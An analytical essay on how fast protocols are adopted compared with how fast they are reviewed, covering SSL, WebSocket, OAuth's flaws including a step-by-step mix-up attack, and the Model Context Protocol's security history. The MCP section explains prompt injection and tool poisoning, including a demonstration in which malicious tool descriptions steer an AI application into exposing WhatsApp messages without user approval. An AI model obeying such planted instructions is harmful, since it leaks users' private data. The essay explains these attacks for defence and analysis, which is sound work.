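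An online shop owner in 1995 who thought Netscape's engineers were careless would still have had a good reason to support SSL, because most of the shop's customers had Netscape's browser.

*The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications* (1996) says SSL succeeded quickly because Netscape had built it into by far the most popular browser and gave the software away. Microsoft, also a famous company, promoted a similar protocol and lost. This suggests that fame wasn't enough, but SSL came first, so timing could also explain the result.

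At least one expert was openly unimpressed by Netscape's name and, in *Re: "random" number seeds vs. Netscape* (1995), told the company not to think of SSL as the universal solution "just because you developed it". Such criticism did not reduce the number of browsers that supported SSL.

The evidence that Google's name mattered is even weaker for WebSocket. Apple, Opera and Mozilla (in test versions of Firefox) followed Chrome in supporting the flawed draft, but they may have done so because they wanted the feature or feared falling behind. *The WebSocket Protocol* (van Kesteren, 2010), which announced Opera's support, described the protocol as "unclear". When the flaw came to light, Mozilla and Opera withdrew their support despite Google's name and Chrome's continued support.

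Web developers needed browser support above all. When Mozilla wrote that few people used WebSocket, one reader replied, "Make it available and we will use it!"

Reputation and distribution power are hard to separate completely, because reputation can create distribution power. Some people presumably installed Chrome because they trusted Google. A better test of reputation alone would be a protocol from a famous company with no popular product to put it in. But if distribution power was the main cause in these cases, warning developers not to be impressed by famous names would have changed very little.

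### What case histories can establish

A case history can show that something is possible and, if the records are good, how it happened. SSL 2.0 shows that a version can survive for twenty years after its replacement, but not that this is common. Comparing it with WebSocket suggests why some repairs are easier, but the cases are fifteen years apart and differ in the number of users, the strength of rival browsers and much else, so the comparison can't show how much each reason mattered.

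These cases are also a biased sample, because people write detailed histories of protocols that were widely used and went wrong. There is less to write about a sound protocol from a famous company, and almost nothing to write about a flawed protocol that nobody used.

Suppose that 100 famous publishers and 1,000 unknown ones each release a protocol, and that a tenth of the protocols in each group have a serious flaw. Researchers examine every protocol from a famous publisher but only one in a hundred of the others, so they find ten flawed protocols in the first group and probably one in the second. Someone who read only those eleven case histories would wrongly conclude that famous publishers were far more dangerous.

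Looking only at protocols that spread creates the opposite problem for the claim that a famous name increases adoption. It leaves out failures like Microsoft's rival to SSL, which makes a famous name look more powerful than it is. To avoid both biases, a researcher would have to choose protocols before knowing how they turned out, for example by following everything that a set of famous and unknown publishers released in a given year.

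## OAuth: adoption by large platforms while the specification was still changing

OAuth is a family of protocols that lets one application act for a user at another service without the user's password. It was developed more carefully than SSL 2.0 or WebSocket. Engineers from many companies designed OAuth 2.0 in an open IETF working group, which also published a list of threats to it. Yet large platforms adopted it more than two years before the group finished the standard, and researchers were still finding flaws in the design in 2016.

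### The authorization code flow

Suppose Maya keeps her photos with a large account provider and wants a printing website to make an album from them. Before OAuth, she might have given the website her password. The website could then have read her email as well, and she could have stopped it only by changing the password.

With OAuth 2.0, the website registers with the provider in advance. It tells the provider the return address to which users should come back, and receives a public identifier and usually a secret. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, describe the steps that follow:

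1. Maya clicks a button on the printing website. The website picks a random value, called the state, and sends her browser to the provider with the state, its identifier and its return address.
2. Maya logs in on the provider's own page and agrees to share her photos.
3. The provider sends her browser back to the return address with the state and a single-use authorization code.
4. The website checks that the state is the one it picked for Maya. If it isn't, someone may be trying to slip another person's code into her session.
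5. The website contacts the provider directly and presents the code, its identifier, its secret and the return address. The provider checks that these match and that nobody has used the code before, then replies with an access token.
6. The website uses the access token to fetch the photos.

The code keeps the token out of the browser, where web addresses can leak to other sites. A thief who gets only the code can't exchange it for the token without the website's secret. But OAuth 2.0 also had an "implicit" mode, in which the provider skipped the code and sent the token through the browser.

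The token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. OAuth 1.0 normally required an application to sign each request with a secret, so a stolen token was useless without that secret.

Many websites also use this flow to log people in, which its designers had not planned for. They use the token to get Maya's user number from the provider, then treat whoever is at that browser as Maya. But the token shows only that Maya gave somebody access to her account, and she may have given that access to a different application.

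### A flaw in the first version

A small group of web developers released OAuth 1.0 in 2007, and Hammer-Lahav and Cook (2008) submitted it to the IETF the following September as a draft titled *OAuth*. Eran Hammer-Lahav, who later went by Eran Hammer, became the protocol's main editor.

In April 2009 the OAuth community disclosed a flaw in the specification, which CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) describes by quoting the official advisory. An attacker logs in to their own account at a printing website and asks it to connect to a photo provider. The attacker saves the link that the website produces, without following it, and persuades another user to click it. That user sees the provider's real page with a request from a real website, and approves the request. The attacker can then complete the process and get whatever the user agreed to share, as SANS,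 a security training organisation, explained.

The flaw could arise even when the website and the provider both followed the specification exactly. Liquidmatrix Security Digest called it obvious from the way the specification was written and wondered how everyone had overlooked it. It also quoted a statement from Twitter, which, like Yahoo and others, had temporarily switched OAuth off.

The repaired version, OAuth 1.0a, added a second code that the application must present to get access. The provider sends this code through the browser of the person who approves the request, in this case Maya, so the attacker doesn't have it.

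Applications and providers both had to change, though Apache's notes on Shindig, its software for hosting small web applications, describe the provider's changes as minor by comparison. Some repairs took months, and LWN's *perl-net-oauth* (2009) reports that users of Fedora Linux got a corrected Perl library for OAuth only in October. Still, a handful of large providers could protect most users at once by refusing connections, which nobody could have done for the millions of servers that used SSL 2.0.

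### Platforms adopt a draft

Many developers found OAuth 1.0 hard to use. Laurie (2010) quotes an email in which David Recordon, who worked on open standards at Facebook, blamed the protocol's signatures. Facebook had already backed a simpler design called OAuth WRAP, and Recordon hoped it would become part of the next version of OAuth.

On 21 April 2010 (date from SiliconANGLE, 2010), Facebook announced that it had adopted OAuth 2.0, "a standard we've co-authored with the open community". OAuth 2.0 was not yet a standard, and the IETF working group's first draft, *OAuth 2.0* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010), came out eight days later. It credited engineers from Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft. By 11 July, after ten revisions in under eleven weeks, the group was on draft 10, *The OAuth 2.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2010). Facebook had more than 400 million users at the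 time, Clint Boulton reported in eWeek.

Facebook's service soon differed from the draft specification. Draft 10 required an application to state what kind of response it wanted, but Facebook didn't. Shane Weeden, an IBM architect whose product implemented OAuth, wrote in *OAuth 2.0 Musings* (2012) that in July 2012 the group was past draft 28 and Facebook was still on draft 12. He thought Facebook had no need to move to a newer draft. Developers wrote their programs for Facebook's interface, and those programs worked.

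OAuth is weak evidence that a publisher's name drives adoption. Facebook, like Netscape, had distribution power, because developers who wanted to reach its users had to use its login system. By 2012 the same was true of a growing share of Google's services. The platforms' names may have mattered more to the smaller providers that copied them, but there seems to be no data on why those providers chose OAuth 2.0.

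### Hammer's resignation

Hammer resigned as lead editor in July 2012, when the specification was nearly finished, and withdrew his name from it. In a blog post, "OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell", he called the protocol "the biggest professional disappointment of my career" (excerpted on a mailing list by Sporny, 2012).

Hammer's main technical complaint was that OAuth 2.0 had dropped signatures and relied entirely on TLS encryption to keep tokens secret, which Hammer argued made them less secure. The new tokens also expired, so applications had to track and renew them, which Hammer thought took more work than dropping the signatures had saved. Hammer also thought that companies selling identity software to large businesses had dominated the group, and that the resulting specification was too loose for one provider's applications to work with another's. In the post, Hammer predicted "major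 security failures in the next couple of years".

Hannes Tschofenig, who chaired the working group, gave a drier account in *Re: Oauth blog post* (2012). He wrote that the group had disagreed with Hammer about some design decisions, including security, and that Hammer had stepped down, which also happens in other groups. He answered the charge that big vendors dominated the group by saying that companies of all sizes took part on the mailing list.

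Weeden disagreed with Hammer about bearer tokens. He argued that applications already had to protect passwords and keys, and that customers didn't think the extra safety of signatures was worth the complexity. He conceded that OAuth 2.0 did not define precisely how programs should work together, but expected "prescriptive repeatable patterns" to emerge. Weeden disclosed that his employer, IBM, sold an OAuth product, so he had an interest in the outcome. In *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, Yaron Goland had answered an earlier attack by Hammer. He argued that the specification already dealt with each threat Hammer named, but allowed that a second layer of protection behind TLS was worth discussing.

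Others who had to work from the text had more sympathy with Hammer. Linkey's *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, written by a developer who had spent weeks building a library from draft 30, agrees that the specification was a mess. The developer's printed copy was full of highlighting and sticky notes. Tschofenig hoped that most web developers would never need to read the specification and, in a message quoted in Tim Bray's reply, wrote that they should ideally just use a library. That is sensible advice, but it makes the quality of a few libraries very important.

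The IETF published the standard, RFC 6749 (Hardt, 2012), on 12 October 2012, with Hardt as its only named editor. The group called OAuth 2.0 a "protocol" in the title of draft 10 but a "framework" by draft 28, which suits a document that leaves many choices to its readers. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, 2013), which catalogues the threats, followed in January 2013. Weeden had contributed to it before the standard came out, so the group did not treat security as an afterthought. But developers who built a Facebook login in 2010 did not have the final version of either document.

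### What researchers found in deployed logins

Three studies from these years examined real logins. In *Signing Me onto Your Accounts through Facebook and Google*, Rui Wang, Shuo Chen and XiaoFeng Wang (2012) watched the messages that passed through the browser and looked for ones an attacker could forge or reuse. They found eight serious flaws at well-known providers and websites, and each flaw let an attacker sign in as someone else. The study gives no failure rate because they searched for flaws without drawing a sample. Some of the flaws were in systems that used OpenID, an older login protocol.

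In *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details* (2012), San-Tsai Sun and Konstantin Beznosov examined three OAuth providers (Facebook, Google and Microsoft) and 96 popular websites that accepted Facebook logins. They found several ways to take over a user's account on a website or read the user's Facebook profile. Although the title refers to implementation, they traced these weaknesses to design decisions that sacrificed security for simplicity.

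In *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*, Eric Chen, Yutong Pei and colleagues (2014) found that 89 of 149 popular mobile apps that used OAuth, about 60 percent, had implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. OAuth's designers had mainly been thinking of websites, and Chen and colleagues pointed to security-critical steps that the specification left confusing or undefined for mobile apps.

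A developer could easily forget to check which application Facebook issued a token to, because the login will pass every ordinary test without that check. Suppose Maya once let a game see her Facebook profile, so the game's owner has a valid token for her account. If the owner can pass that token to the printing website, and the website checks with Facebook only whose token it is, the website will log the owner in as Maya.

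Well-funded teams also made serious mistakes. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* describes how the researcher Egor Homakov combined a bug in Chrome with a weakness in Facebook's OAuth to obtain people's credentials. Homakov wanted Facebook in particular to fix its side because "they are the biggest provider and their decisions matter". *Lessons from breaking and defending OAuth 2.0 in practice* (Labunets, 2016) reports that Labunets and Homakov had bypassed OAuth protections at Facebook, GitHub and Google. It argues that bearer tokens made developers' work easier but moved the complexity into the communication between applications, where attackers now looked for it.

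### A proof that failed in four places

The flaws in the 89 apps could still have been their developers' mistakes. Checking whether the specification itself was sound required an analysis that assumed everyone followed it correctly.

In 2016, Fett and colleagues published what they describe as the first extensive formal analysis of the OAuth standard. They built a mathematical model of the web, with browsers, servers and attackers who can send any message they can construct from what they have seen. The model included all four of OAuth's modes running at the same time, and assumed that honest websites and providers followed the published security advice. They then tried to prove that an attacker can't reach a user's data, log in as the user, or trick the user into a session under the attacker's account. While attempting the proof, they found four attacks that made it fail.

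The simplest flaw concerns how a provider sends Maya back after she types her password. Web servers can redirect a browser in several ways, and a 307 redirect makes the browser resend the form she just submitted to the next site. If a malicious website started the login, it receives her password. The standard treated the type of redirect as "an implementation detail". Fett and colleagues proposed requiring a 303 redirect, which reliably drops the form.

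Another attack uses the state value, which is part of the page's address when Maya returns to the printing website. If she follows a link from that page, her browser may send the full address to the linked site. An attacker who owns that site can use the state to log her in under the attacker's account and see anything she uploads there. The researchers confirmed this flaw in Facebook's own PHP SDK, so a developer who followed Tschofenig's advice to use the provider's library could have inherited it.

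A third attack worked on the *New York Times* website. Some websites gave each provider a different return address and assumed that anyone who arrived at an address had come from the matching provider. A malicious provider could send Maya to an honest provider's address with a code for the attacker's account, and the website would log her in to that account. Websites can prevent this by recording which provider she chose at the start.

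### The mix-up attack

But websites that kept such a record were open to the most serious of the four attacks. Suppose the printing website accepts logins from Maya's provider and from a small provider that an attacker secretly runs, and the website uses the same return address for both.

1. Maya chooses her usual provider. The attacker, who is on the same Wi-Fi network, intercepts this request and changes her choice to the attacker's provider. (The request often had no encryption, since it contained nothing secret.)
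2. The website records the attacker's provider as her choice and tries to send her browser there. The attacker changes this message too, so that her browser goes to her usual provider after all.
3. Maya sees the genuine login page, over an encrypted connection, and logs in.
4. Her provider sends her browser back to the website with the code and the correct state.
5. The website looks up its record and sends the code to the attacker's provider to exchange it for a token. The attacker now has Maya's code.
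6. The attacker starts a fresh login at the website, selects Maya's provider, and inserts her code in the reply. The website exchanges the code with her provider, learns that it belongs to Maya, and logs the attacker in as her.

The website's secret doesn't prevent this, because the website itself presents the secret in the last step. If a website has no secret, the attacker can also exchange the code directly and download Maya's photos. Another version of the attack needs no access to the network. Maya chooses the attacker's provider herself and it forwards her to her usual one, though an observant user might notice this.

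Maya did nothing wrong in the Wi-Fi version, and the website and her provider both followed the specification. But the reply in step 4 doesn't identify the provider that sent it. Fett and colleagues proposed that every provider add its identity to this reply. The website would then detect that the reply came from Maya's usual provider, not the one in its record, and would stop before sending the code to anyone. The attacker can't change the identity because this part of the exchange is encrypted.

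With all four fixes in place, Fett and colleagues proved that OAuth has the properties they wanted, though for the property about sessions they had to assume an attacker who can't tamper with the network. The proof also requires honest websites to have no flaws that let outsiders run scripts on their pages, to use encryption for every OAuth address, and to pick a new state for each login. Their model leaves out features such as logging out and withdrawing access. Like the 2005 proof for WPA2, the proof doesn't rule out attacks that use what its model omits.

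### The slow repair

The working group confirmed the attacks and invited the researchers to present them. By the time their paper appeared, the group had drafted a fix for the mix-up attack, but the IETF did not publish it until March 2022, almost twelve years after Facebook launched its support for OAuth 2.0. The fix, RFC 9207, defines the issuer parameter, a field in which the provider identifies itself.

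The parameter works only if providers send it and applications check it. An application can also defend itself without waiting for providers or the new standard, by using a separate return address for each provider and checking that the reply arrives at the address for the provider it has on record. Websites that accepted only Facebook logins never had the problem.

In January 2025 the IETF published RFC 9700, a guide to current security practice that covers the mix-up attack and many older problems. It requires exact matches for return addresses and advises against the implicit mode in most cases. Developers who wanted to use OAuth safely now had to read both the 2012 standard and these corrections to it.

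*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) combines the OAuth standard and its later updates in one document. Draft 17, of October 2026, leaves out the features described in RFC 9700 as insecure, including the implicit mode. The previous draft already had sections on 307 redirects and both defences against the mix-up attack. OAuth 2.1 is still a draft, and the IETF working group now plans to submit it for approval in December 2026. In spring 2026, the group's IETF page still showed a target of July 2021, and slides from an earlier meeting had scheduled a final round of comments before the summer 2025 meeting.

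Researchers are still finding problems. At a meeting in March 2026, according to the IETF's minutes, Kaixuan Luo objected that requiring the issuer's identity in the reply would not be enough to prevent mix-ups. The IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), a draft supplement to RFC 9700, describes an attack in which a malicious provider obtains the proof of identity that an application uses to log in to an honest provider, and then impersonates the application. Malicious providers are a more immediate concern for software that connects to unfamiliar providers than they were when most websites offered two or three famous ones. Model Context Protocol's *IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) lists mix-up protection among the OAuth topics that MCP's authorization work depends on.

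### Early adoption, a flexible specification or careless developers

Early adoption does not seem to have been the main problem. Waiting for the finished standard would have spared adopters the confusion of the drafts, but RFC 6749 still contained the mix-up and 307 redirect flaws, and the threat catalogue listed neither. A bank that waited until 2013 and followed every recommendation could still have been exposed if it accepted several providers. The 2014 study also examined apps well after the standard was published, although some of those apps were probably older than the standard.

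Early adoption may have done its damage indirectly. Once hundreds of thousands of programs used Facebook's version, the working group could hardly require something that those programs didn't do. This would help explain why the group left so much optional. But the companies in the group also had different needs that a looser text could satisfy, and Hammer blamed those needs rather than Facebook's early adoption.

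Carelessness explains some of the failures. Developers left out the state parameter or gave it a value that never changed, even though the drafts explained its purpose. But carelessness doesn't explain much when six in ten popular apps get something wrong and Facebook's own library has flaws. People make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, and a good design doesn't let every mistake become a vulnerability. To prevent the token mix-up between the game and the printing website, for instance, a developer had to add a check whose absence no user would notice.

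The flexible specification therefore looks like the biggest cause. It directly accounts for the 307 redirect, and it left thousands of developers to work out for themselves which optional parts were essential. Weeden was right that safer patterns would emerge, but RFC 9700 did not collect them until 2025. Flexibility also let the same framework serve websites, phones and large businesses. A strict protocol for websites alone might have left app developers to invent something worse.

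The mix-up attack doesn't fit any of the three explanations very well. The designers overlooked it, and so did the many people who read the drafts over two and a half years. A competent reviewer in 2010 might well have missed it too, because it requires two providers, one of them malicious, and a website that behaves correctly throughout. By that standard, the attack doesn't show that platforms adopted OAuth 2.0 too early. The 2009 flaw in OAuth 1.0 is a better example of something an early review should have caught.

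Hammer's prediction of serious failures came true, but signatures would not have prevented many of them. In the mix-up attack, the website exchanges the stolen code, and it would have signed that request too. Signatures would have helped when an attacker stole a token and used it directly, so Hammer's argument for a second layer of protection still holds.

### Compared with sharing passwords

All of these flaws have to be weighed against the earlier practice of giving applications your password. Hardt and colleagues list its problems. The application has to store the password, often unencrypted, and can access everything in the account indefinitely. Anyone who breaks into the application also gets the password and can try it on other services where the user has reused it. With OAuth, the user can give a printing website access only to their photos and cancel it later without affecting other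 applications.

An attack on OAuth usually needs a particular mistake or a malicious provider, but every application that stored passwords was a danger even when everyone behaved well. Delaying OAuth for several more years of review would therefore probably have done more harm than good.

The comparison favors the drafts of OAuth 2.0 less, because by April 2010 platforms could also have used OAuth 1.0a. It already did away with password sharing, its known design flaw had been fixed, and Facebook's own programmers used it to connect to Google and other partners. Recordon would answer that a protocol with signatures is no use to developers who can't get them to work, and that some would have gone back to asking for passwords. He may have been right, but nobody seems to have recorded how many developers gave up on OAuth 1.0a or what they did instead.

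## Model Context Protocol from release to repair

Anthropic released MCP without rules for authorization, and its maintainers added OAuth four months later, in March 2025. The omission was understandable because MCP's creators were mostly thinking of programs on one person's computer, and people don't usually log in to such programs.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host runs a client for each server it connects to, and this component handles the messages to and from that server. Suppose the developer at the accounting firm has built a server that looks up invoices, and a customer asks an AI assistant which invoices are overdue.

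1. The client requests the server's list of tools. The server sends each tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language.
2. The host puts this list into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers, along with the customer's question.
3. The model can't look anything up itself, so it writes a request to use the invoice tool.
4. The host may ask the customer to approve the request. The client then sends it to the server.
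5. The server returns the invoices, the host adds them to the context, and the model writes its answer.

Servers can also offer resources, such as documents, which the application selects, and prompts, which are ready-made text that the user selects. But in an interview with Latent Space, MCP's creators estimated that tools made up at least 95 percent of integrations. So in nearly all cases the model, rather than the user or a programmer, decides when to use a server.

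A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The process often has the same permissions as the host, so it can read the same files. A remote server runs on another machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages.

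A local server has little need to check who sent a request, because its only client is the program that started it, but a remote server that holds many customers' invoices has to check every request. The first version of MCP already allowed connections over HTTP, so its lack of rules for these checks mattered from the start to anyone who used HTTP.

### Tool poisoning

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. For example, a supplier could send the customer an invoice with instructions for AI assistants in the notes field, and step 5 would add them to the model's context, even with no malicious or malfunctioning program involved.

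Tool poisoning is a prompt injection placed in a tool's description, so it reaches the model in step 2, before anyone has used the tool.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. Language models have no equally firm separation. The model receives the tool descriptions, the customer's question and the attacker's text together, and has to infer which parts to treat as instructions.

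The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the application into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. To make the attack harder to notice, the researchers had the malicious server show a harmless description at installation and switch to the harmful one after its second use. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in the WhatsApp server, so a review of that server alone would have missed it.

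OAuth doesn't help in such a case, because the user has given the application permission to use both servers. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the owner of a malicious server can use a false label.

A specification could require hosts to show users each tool description for approval and to ask again whenever it changes. That would have made the WhatsApp attack harder, though it wouldn't protect people who click "allow" without reading. Keeping descriptions out of the context isn't practical, because the model needs them to choose a tool.

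### What the creators had in mind

In mid-2024, David Soria Parra was building internal tools for Anthropic's programmers and was tired of copying text by hand between a code editor and Claude Desktop, the company's chat application. In about July, Soria Parra therefore proposed the protocol that became MCP to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. They told Latent Space that MCP was mostly the two of them "in a room riffing" and was not part of a big strategy. About a month before the release, employees tried MCP at an internal hackathon, where the projects included a server that controlled a 3D printer.

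A developer who assumed that a leading AI company had planned the protocol for years would have been wrong. That doesn't make the design bad. (A small group wrote OAuth 1.0 too, with mixed results.)

Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers took many ideas from the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which Microsoft created so that any code editor could support any programming language. They also studied criticisms of LSP and chose conventional designs wherever they didn't need a new idea. The Latent Space essay describes building on LSP as an advantage for MCP, because starting from a successful protocol reduces the risk of repeating old mistakes.

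But LSP's record comes from easier conditions. It usually connects an editor to a helper program on the same machine, and its designers didn't have to worry about a language model following instructions in the messages. Developers who trusted MCP because of LSP were also relying on borrowed credibility, though it came from an earlier protocol rather than from Anthropic.

### Why developers adopted it

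In November 2024, Anthropic had much less distribution power than Netscape or Google had with their browsers. Its own host was Claude Desktop, and one essayist was willing to bet that only a small percentage of AI engineers had downloaded it. MCP is therefore a better test of reputation's effect than SSL or WebSocket.

Several coding tools, including Copilot and Cursor, added support for the protocol in the initial excitement after its release. An unknown publisher would probably not have had such a launch. Interest then faded until a two-hour workshop in February 2025, where an Anthropic engineer explained the protocol in depth and announced an official registry of servers. Video of the workshop got almost 300,000 views in a week. The essay's author, who had booked the speaker, thought the workshop had only added to interest that was already growing.

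The essay argues for the importance of the name by comparing MCP with its rivals. Older standards such as OpenAPI, a format for describing web services, could do mostly the same things, and startups had offered alternatives, some with tens of thousands of GitHub stars and tens of millions of dollars in funding. The essay concludes that a standard from a big AI laboratory is "very simply more likely to succeed" than anyone else's. But it also says that MCP suited AI agents better than OpenAPI did, had a more detailed specification than many competitors, and was easier to add to existing applications than the startups' products. Any of these advantages could also explain MCP's success against these rivals.

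The author also writes that MCP is valuable because "AI influencers deem it so", which is close to Katz and Shapiro's model, where buyers' expectations can determine which product wins. The essay doesn't report what adopters believed, so it can't show whether they chose MCP because of such expectations or because they trusted Anthropic's engineers.

Anthropic's name probably brought MCP early attention. Whether it also brought lasting adoption is unproven, and the name apparently wasn't enough during the three months before the workshop.

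### Rivals' support and download counts

OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in spring 2025. They had little reason to rely on a competitor's reputation, and both could afford their own security reviews. They more likely wanted to give their customers access to the servers that developers had already built. Adoption after their announcements is weaker evidence of the effect of Anthropic's reputation, because by then three famous AI companies backed MCP.

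In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's SDKs at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. As with the Postgres server, automated downloads make this a poor count of users. A project whose testing system installs the SDK afresh 200 times a day would add 6,000 downloads a month, and about 67,000 such projects would account for the total. Other packages also install the SDK automatically, so some of the developers behind these downloads never chose MCP.

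The fourfold growth is probably more informative than the total, although AI agents that build and test software may have caused part of it. Anthropic also lists more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and says millions of people use them every day. These figures are better evidence of real use, but they also come from Anthropic and don't show why anybody adopted the protocol.

### Five versions

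Each version of the specification since the first has changed the authorization rules.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| 26 March 2025 | Added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Separated MCP servers from the systems that issue tokens; required clients to state which server each token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Added another standard way to find a login provider; let servers request further permissions as needed |
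| 28 July 2026 | Required clients to check the issuer's identity when a reply includes it; tied a client's credentials to the provider that issued them |

Model Context Protocol's March 2025 changelog calls the first set of rules "comprehensive", but those rules left a serious gap. Suppose a customer connects an assistant to both the accounting firm's server and an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar server received a token that also worked at the accounting firm, its owner could fetch the invoices. The June 2025 changelog lists the remedy, which requires the client to name the server it wants a token for so that the provider can issue one that works only there.

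Maya's printing website registered with each provider in advance, but an MCP client can't always do that because it may connect to a server that the client's developers have never heard of. One solution is for the client to register automatically when it connects. Model Context Protocol's November 2025 authorization rules recommend another method, in which the client's developer publishes a description of the client at a web address where providers can read it. The same version also made it easier to use existing company login systems by supporting OpenID Connect's method of finding a provider, according to Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog.

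By then the project had expert help. In *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, Parecki (2025), an editor of OAuth 2.1, describes several months of work to make the rules suitable for large companies as well as hobbyists.

MCP was released on 25 November 2024, the only one of its four dates that is certain. Wide adoption came in spring 2025, or a few months earlier if support from Copilot is enough to count as wide adoption. The first substantial outside security analysis came no later than the academic benchmark of August 2025. The delay between adoption and analysis was therefore between zero and nine months.

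The Model Context Protocol specification gained its first authorization rules in March 2025, a remedy for misdirected tokens in June 2025, and a defence against the mix-up attack in July 2026. The July 2026 changelog lists no fix for tool poisoning.

These dates don't clearly support the claim that adoption outran review. OpenAI and Google announced support around when the first authorization rules appeared.

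### The NSA's judgement

A better argument for that claim is that MCP still lacked important protections long after companies had begun to rely on it. The NSA argued this in May 2026, writing that MCP's spread had outpaced its security model. It found the protocol in use in finance, law and other industries, although the specification still didn't require servers to connect a session to an identity. The specification also didn't require implementers to limit how long a token worked, or to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct an attack. The NSA thought such gaps needed attention before anyone could confidently use MCP in security-critical settings.

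The Latent Space essay had praised MCP's "VERY good spec", but the NSA called the design "flexible and underspecified". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a specification can define exactly how two programs communicate and still leave developers to decide who may do what.

The NSA's paper is an expert judgement and doesn't measure adoption or losses. Several of its examples are researchers' demonstrations, and another is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, that its developers had already fixed. Unlike most of the companies that publish warnings about MCP, the NSA has no security product to sell. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports that data leaks had already occurred, but it also concentrates on types of attack and defences.

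Using MCP for health records or payments without adding the missing controls was premature by the competent-reviewer standard. But a programmer who connected Claude Desktop to a folder of public documents had little to lose and didn't need to wait for rules about tokens.

### What the July 2026 version repaired

The NSA had criticized MCP for letting servers send requests to clients, because this reverses the usual arrangement and creates new ways to attack. In the July 2026 version, a server that needs more information must indicate this in its reply, and the client then repeats the original request with the information added. The maintainers also removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it.

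Outside reviewers looked at this version before its release. In June, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported Akamai's view that the changes removed some old risks and created new ones. For example, if the server no longer stores what happened earlier in a task, the client may have to keep that record, and an attacker might alter it. Akamai sells security services, but it was right to examine the design while the maintainers could still change it easily.

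Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four main SDKs supported the new version by the end of its first day. Kale also warns that the new design leaves more enforcement to developers, so companies that update the library without changing their own security checks may still be exposed.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, points out that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. The specification also requires new clients to accept certain replies in the old format, which keeps old servers working but gives their owners less reason to update.

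The issuer check shows a drawback of repairing a protocol late. Clients must now compare the issuer's identity with the one they expected, a defence Fett and colleagues proposed against the mix-up attack. But the rules only recommend that providers send this identity, so a client may have nothing to compare if a provider leaves it out. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the check leaves open the possibility of later requiring providers to send it.

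Developers working on one of Model Context Protocol's own SDKs first tried a stricter check. If a provider had announced that it would send its identity, the SDK rejected any login without it. Tests failed because existing applications passed only the authorization code to the SDK and dropped the provider's identity, so the SDK rejected legitimate logins. The developers then relaxed the check for those applications. Their users will get full protection only when somebody rewrites each application's login code.

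Existing installations have therefore made MCP harder to repair, but much less than they did for SSL 2.0. The maintainers have changed basic parts of the protocol several times in under two years, which they could hardly have done if every old server had to stop working on the same day.

### The dispute over local servers

To start a local server, an application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it without checking that it starts an MCP server. This is fine if the application's owner wrote the command. But some applications let other people influence it, for instance through a settings page that anyone on the internet can reach. An outsider may then be able to run other programs on that machine.

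In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX's researchers had run commands on six live production platforms and reported vulnerabilities in ten products. They wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs so that every product built on them would be safer. According to OX, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX sells software that detects this use of MCP, so it gains from the publicity, but other security specialists accept that the vulnerabilities in the individual products are real.

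The scale is less certain. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic who has built a rival tool, gives 73 million downloads for MCP's Python SDK and 57 million and 22 million for two packages that depend on it. The total, 152 million, is probably the source of OX's "150M+". If so, one installation can count twice, because installing a dependent package may also download the SDK. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate.

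flyingpenguin also quotes Anthropic's reply, which said that running a command was an explicit part of how local servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". Google, Cursor and the makers of two popular AI libraries gave OX similar answers. The project's published policy takes the same general approach to local servers. Model Context Protocol explains there that a malicious local server can already run any code it likes, because the user has started it, and that the SDK's local connection "is not a sandbox".

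OX's best argument is that one safe default would protect more people than thousands of separate precautions. Developers often don't know that a setting can be run as a command, and those who do may still get the protection wrong. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had restricted the commands that users could enter, and OX got past the restrictions. When OX published its findings, it listed only three of the ten products as patched. OAuth's history also supports this argument, since many developers skipped checks that the specification had left to them.

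The best argument for Anthropic is that this part of the SDK is meant to start programs. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, points out that many ordinary programming tools, including Git and npm, run commands from files on disk. On this view, a vulnerability exists only where an application lets an untrusted person write the command. Hirschberg also works for a security company, but it had no obvious reason to play down a threat that a rival had discovered. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives the technical version of this argument, which is that filtering commands in the SDK would either break local servers or move the attack one layer down.

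The Flowise case also supports this objection. Many local servers start through general-purpose programs that can run almost any code. A list of permitted commands in the SDK would have to include those programs, so it could fail the same way Flowise's restrictions did.

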